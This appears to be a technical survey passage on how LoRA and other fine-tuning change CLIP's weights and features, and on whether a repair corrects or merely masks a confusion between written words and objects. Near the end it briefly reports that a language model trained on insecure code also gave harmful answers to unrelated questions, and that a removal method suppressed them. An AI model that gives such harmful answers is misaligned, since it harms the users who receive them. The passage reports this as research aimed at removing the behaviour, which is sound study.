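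*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) found that in the language models LLaMA2-7B and RoBERTa, LoRA often created strong new directions nearly perpendicular to all the original ones, while full fine-tuning almost never did. Shrinking these directions after training restored much of what the model had forgotten, with little loss on the new task. LoRA might also add such directions in CLIP, and the similarity measure could easily miss them.

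Gentile and colleagues also split the update, meaning the difference between the old and new matrices, into directions and named each one. GPT-5-mini judged most of the names relevant to the task. For example, training on flowers produced a direction named "alpine flowers", and training on pets produced one named "english bulldog".

This agreement is less surprising than it looks, because training that compares pictures with class names moves the picture embeddings along differences between the class names' embeddings. The update's output directions should therefore resemble the names. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) tested this with synthetic financial charts. After the model was trained with the names of chart patterns as labels, 41 of 96 heads had changed along directions that matched financial terms. When the same images had generic phrases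 as labels, the model still learned to sort the charts, but no head's changes matched financial terms.

In the taxi example, both updates write along the same output direction, (1, 0), so identifying that direction wouldn't distinguish them either. They differ in what they detect, which is exactly b for one and c for the other, so an analysis of a repair needs the input directions as well.

The experiment also tested only a narrow form of fine-tuning. According to the supplement by Gentile and colleagues, even the "full" fine-tuning changed only the value and output matrices in the last four layers. It left the MLPs, the earlier layers, and the query and key matrices unchanged, though a repair could work by changing the query and key matrices so that a head attends less to sticky notes. The results suggest that a model can learn an ordinary classification task without large changes to the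 value-output matrices, but they provide little evidence about how a repair works.

Small weight changes aren't evidence against a correction, because they can have large effects. In the chart experiment, training changed the value-output matrices by only about 1% of their size on average, yet the full set of updates raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%.

### Undoing all or part of an update

A LoRA update is easy to remove, and it is tempting to use this as a test. If the confusion returns without the update, perhaps it was there all along. But the repaired matrix is W + BA, and

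$$(W+BA)-BA=W$$

for any update. Subtracting it restores the original encoder with all its confusions, whether the repair was a correction or a mask. In the taxi example, the cosine goes back to 0.8 in both cases.

Undoing only part of an update is more informative, but the results are easy to misread. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the last six layers of CLIP on several tasks. They then restored one kind of matrix to its original weights while keeping the other changes, and separately kept the changes to one kind of matrix while restoring everything else.

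| Task and encoder | Accuracy before and after training | Points lost when value-output changes are undone | Share of the gain from value-output changes alone | Share of the gain from MLP changes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, ViT-L/14 | 13.6% to 98.5% | 0.0 | 81% | 99% |
| Flowers, ViT-L/14 | 78.7% to 99.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 86% |
| Satellite images, ViT-L/14 | 47.0% to 97.7% | 1.0 | 87% | 96% |
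| Aircraft, ViT-L/14 | 31.1% to 74.3% | 6.1 | 43% | 68% |
| Flowers, ViT-B/16 | 69.7% to 97.4% | 3.0 | 44% | 81% |

Undoing the value-output changes did not lower accuracy on the charts, although those changes alone produced most of the gain. The MLP changes could evidently have nearly the same effect. Undoing the value-output changes did reduce the correct label's average lead over the next-highest-scoring label, from 7.6 to 6.1. Part of a repair may therefore contribute even when removing it leaves accuracy unchanged.

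The shares in the last two columns add up to more than 100% because the two sets of changes correct many of the same errors. On the satellite images, either set alone corrected the same 81% of the original model's mistakes, but on the aircraft the overlap was only 25%. Randomly selected weight changes, equal in number to the value-output changes, recovered 26% to 61% of the improvement in the loss. The value-output changes always recovered more, so the choice of component matters, but the learning is spread over much of the network.

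An analysis of value-output matrices alone can miss much of the effect of fine-tuning. The MLP changes recovered more of the gain than the value-output changes did on every task. But these were all ordinary classification tasks, so the proportions could differ when fine-tuning is used to repair entanglement.

### Learned features before and after

Sparse autoencoders can show whether training gives an encoder new features or changes how it uses old ones. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained one with 49,152 features on the patch and class tokens of CLIP ViT-B/16. They used it to compare ordinary CLIP with CLIP adapted with MaPLe, which keeps all of CLIP's weights frozen and learns a few extra tokens for both encoders.

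For each class, they counted the features that were among the most active before and after fine-tuning. The feature counts are averages over the trained classes. They trained MaPLe on half of each dataset's classes, and the last column gives accuracy on the other half.

| Dataset | Features active before and after | Newly active features | Accuracy on trained classes | Accuracy on other classes |
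|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.8 | 0.0 | 56.3% to 88.1% | 69.3% to 68.4% |
| Car models | 11.2 | 0.1 | 53.5% to 56.2% | 66.5% to 60.6% |
| Textures | 8.9 | 1.7 | 53.1% to 75.2% | 53.4% to 55.6% |
| Satellite images | 6.9 | 4.1 | 42.6% to 73.1% | 62.4% to 55.8% |

On the flower images, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the most active features barely changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that the method mostly learns new links between existing features and the class names. The satellite images were the main exception among the 11 datasets.

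These links seem to be specific to the trained classes. As the last column shows, accuracy fell slightly on the other flowers and by almost seven points on the other satellite classes. A repair that worked this way might help the encoder tell a hose from a snake but not a rope from a snake. We can't infer from this comparison how a LoRA repair behaves, though, because MaPLe doesn't change the weights.

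Ordinary fine-tuning can change the features a great deal. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), Morelli, Uselis and colleagues trained a dictionary on the original ViT-B/16 and applied it to versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. CKA measures how similar two sets of embeddings are, ignoring rotation and overall size, with a maximum of 1. The dictionary's error is the share of variation in the embeddings that it fails to reproduce.

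| Encoder | CKA with the original | Dictionary error | Original features kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average on four harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Weights averaged with the original | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on any change in the embedding | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
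| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The 19% figure needs careful interpretation because an error above 1 means that the dictionary no longer describes the embeddings at all. Some "lost" concepts may therefore have moved to directions the dictionary doesn't contain. But rotation alone can't explain a CKA of 0.40, so the embeddings must also have changed in some other way.

This seems to conflict with the stable weights Gentile and colleagues found, but they trained far fewer weights on much smaller datasets. Whether features stay stable evidently depends on the training. LoRA trains few weights, which may limit the change, but neither experiment measured its effect on SAE features.

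Morelli and colleagues propose SAE-FT, which penalises features that were inactive in the original model but allows existing features to grow or shrink. Its high stability is partly a result of this penalty. In one example, CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner, a similar sailing ship. After fine-tuning, the "pirate ship" and "schooner" features were both still active, but "pirate ship" was now stronger.

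Keeping the old features seems to help on unfamiliar pictures, but which features are kept may matter less than how much the embedding changes. The simple penalty on any change did almost as well as SAE-FT while keeping 67% of the features. None of the four harder versions of ImageNet tested for a particular entanglement.

### When reweighting is a correction

Fine-tuning can correct an entanglement, rather than mask it, even if the encoder keeps its old features. In the taxi example, suppose that training multiplies the second output coordinate by four. The taxi stays at (1, 0) and the word moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 2.4), so their cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.32. The encoder has no new features and the two concepts still share the first coordinate, but the second coordinate, where they differ, now has more weight. The correction applies whether the word is written on paper, on a van door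 or anywhere else, because the scaling doesn't depend on the background.

Reweighting can therefore correct a read-out failure, such as the one with colour pairings in simple scenes, but not a representation failure, because it can only amplify differences that the embedding already encodes.

Last-layer retraining can identify which kind of failure a repair has to address. Researchers freeze the encoder and train a new linear classifier on data in which the misleading cue is equally common in every class. If the classifier does well on the worst group, the embedding already contained the information it needed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023), cited by Păduraru and colleagues, found that a linear classifier can usually separate real evidence from spurious cues in a network's final layer, though their finding wasn't specific to CLIP.

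The test is most useful before a repair. In the original taxi encoder, a classifier that uses only the second coordinate gives 0 for the taxi and 0.6 for the word, so it can separate them without any change to the encoder. It gives the same values after either update, so we can't use it to distinguish the correction from the mask.

If a last layer trained on balanced data already works on the frozen encoder, training the encoder with LoRA may bring little benefit and adds a risk of new shortcuts. A search tool that compares stored vectors with free text is a harder case because it has no fixed list of classes to train a last layer on.

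### Relearning, and a direct test of LoRA

Another possible test is how quickly a repaired model relearns its old mistake. In small language models, Jain and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability and leaves the ability in place. A little more training then brings it back. If CLIP repairs work this way, a repaired encoder should relearn the link between a word and an object faster than an encoder that never had it would learn it.

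However, fast relearning wouldn't prove that a repair was a mask. In the taxi example, the two updates are the same size, so the correction and the mask are equally close to the original weights, and a short run of training could undo either one. The test would need comparison encoders with known corrections, and no published relearning test of a repaired CLIP has been found.

No direct before-and-after test of a LoRA repair on CLIP has been reported. The hard-positive results come closest because they include a LoRA repair, but they measure only the repaired model's answers. Gentile and colleagues examined LoRA's weights, but not in a repair. Lim and colleagues examined features but did not use LoRA. In October 2026, Liao and colleagues still described LoRA training restricted to the value-output matrices as an untested extension of their method.

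LoRA should be easier to inspect than full fine-tuning, because a rank-8 update responds to only eight input directions in each matrix. For a repair against written words, a researcher could do the following:

1. Find the patches that give the largest values along each of the update's input directions.
2. Check whether those patches show writing, or something that merely accompanied it in training, such as white paper.
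3. Test the repaired encoder on writing without the paper and on paper without the writing.
4. Switch off one direction of the update at a time, and repeat the test.

The rows of A give one set of input directions, but a different A, paired with a different B, can give the same product BA. It would therefore be better to use the main input directions of BA.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, use these directions in language models. They prove that the strongest direction in a LoRA update approximates the spurious factor if that factor has a consistent effect across examples and produces much larger training gradients than the task does. Their method records the strongest input direction v and output direction u in each adapted layer, discards the update, and trains again with the gradient g replaced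 by

$$g-(u^\top g\,v)\,uv^\top$$

This prevents the new update from using that pair of directions, but doesn't change what the original model already had there. In one experiment, training a language model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method removed those answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task.

The proof doesn't apply directly to a CLIP repair, where the strongest direction could be the correction itself, particularly if the repair has only one confusion to fix. Someone would still have to look at the patches that activate that direction and test whether it responds to the word or the paper.
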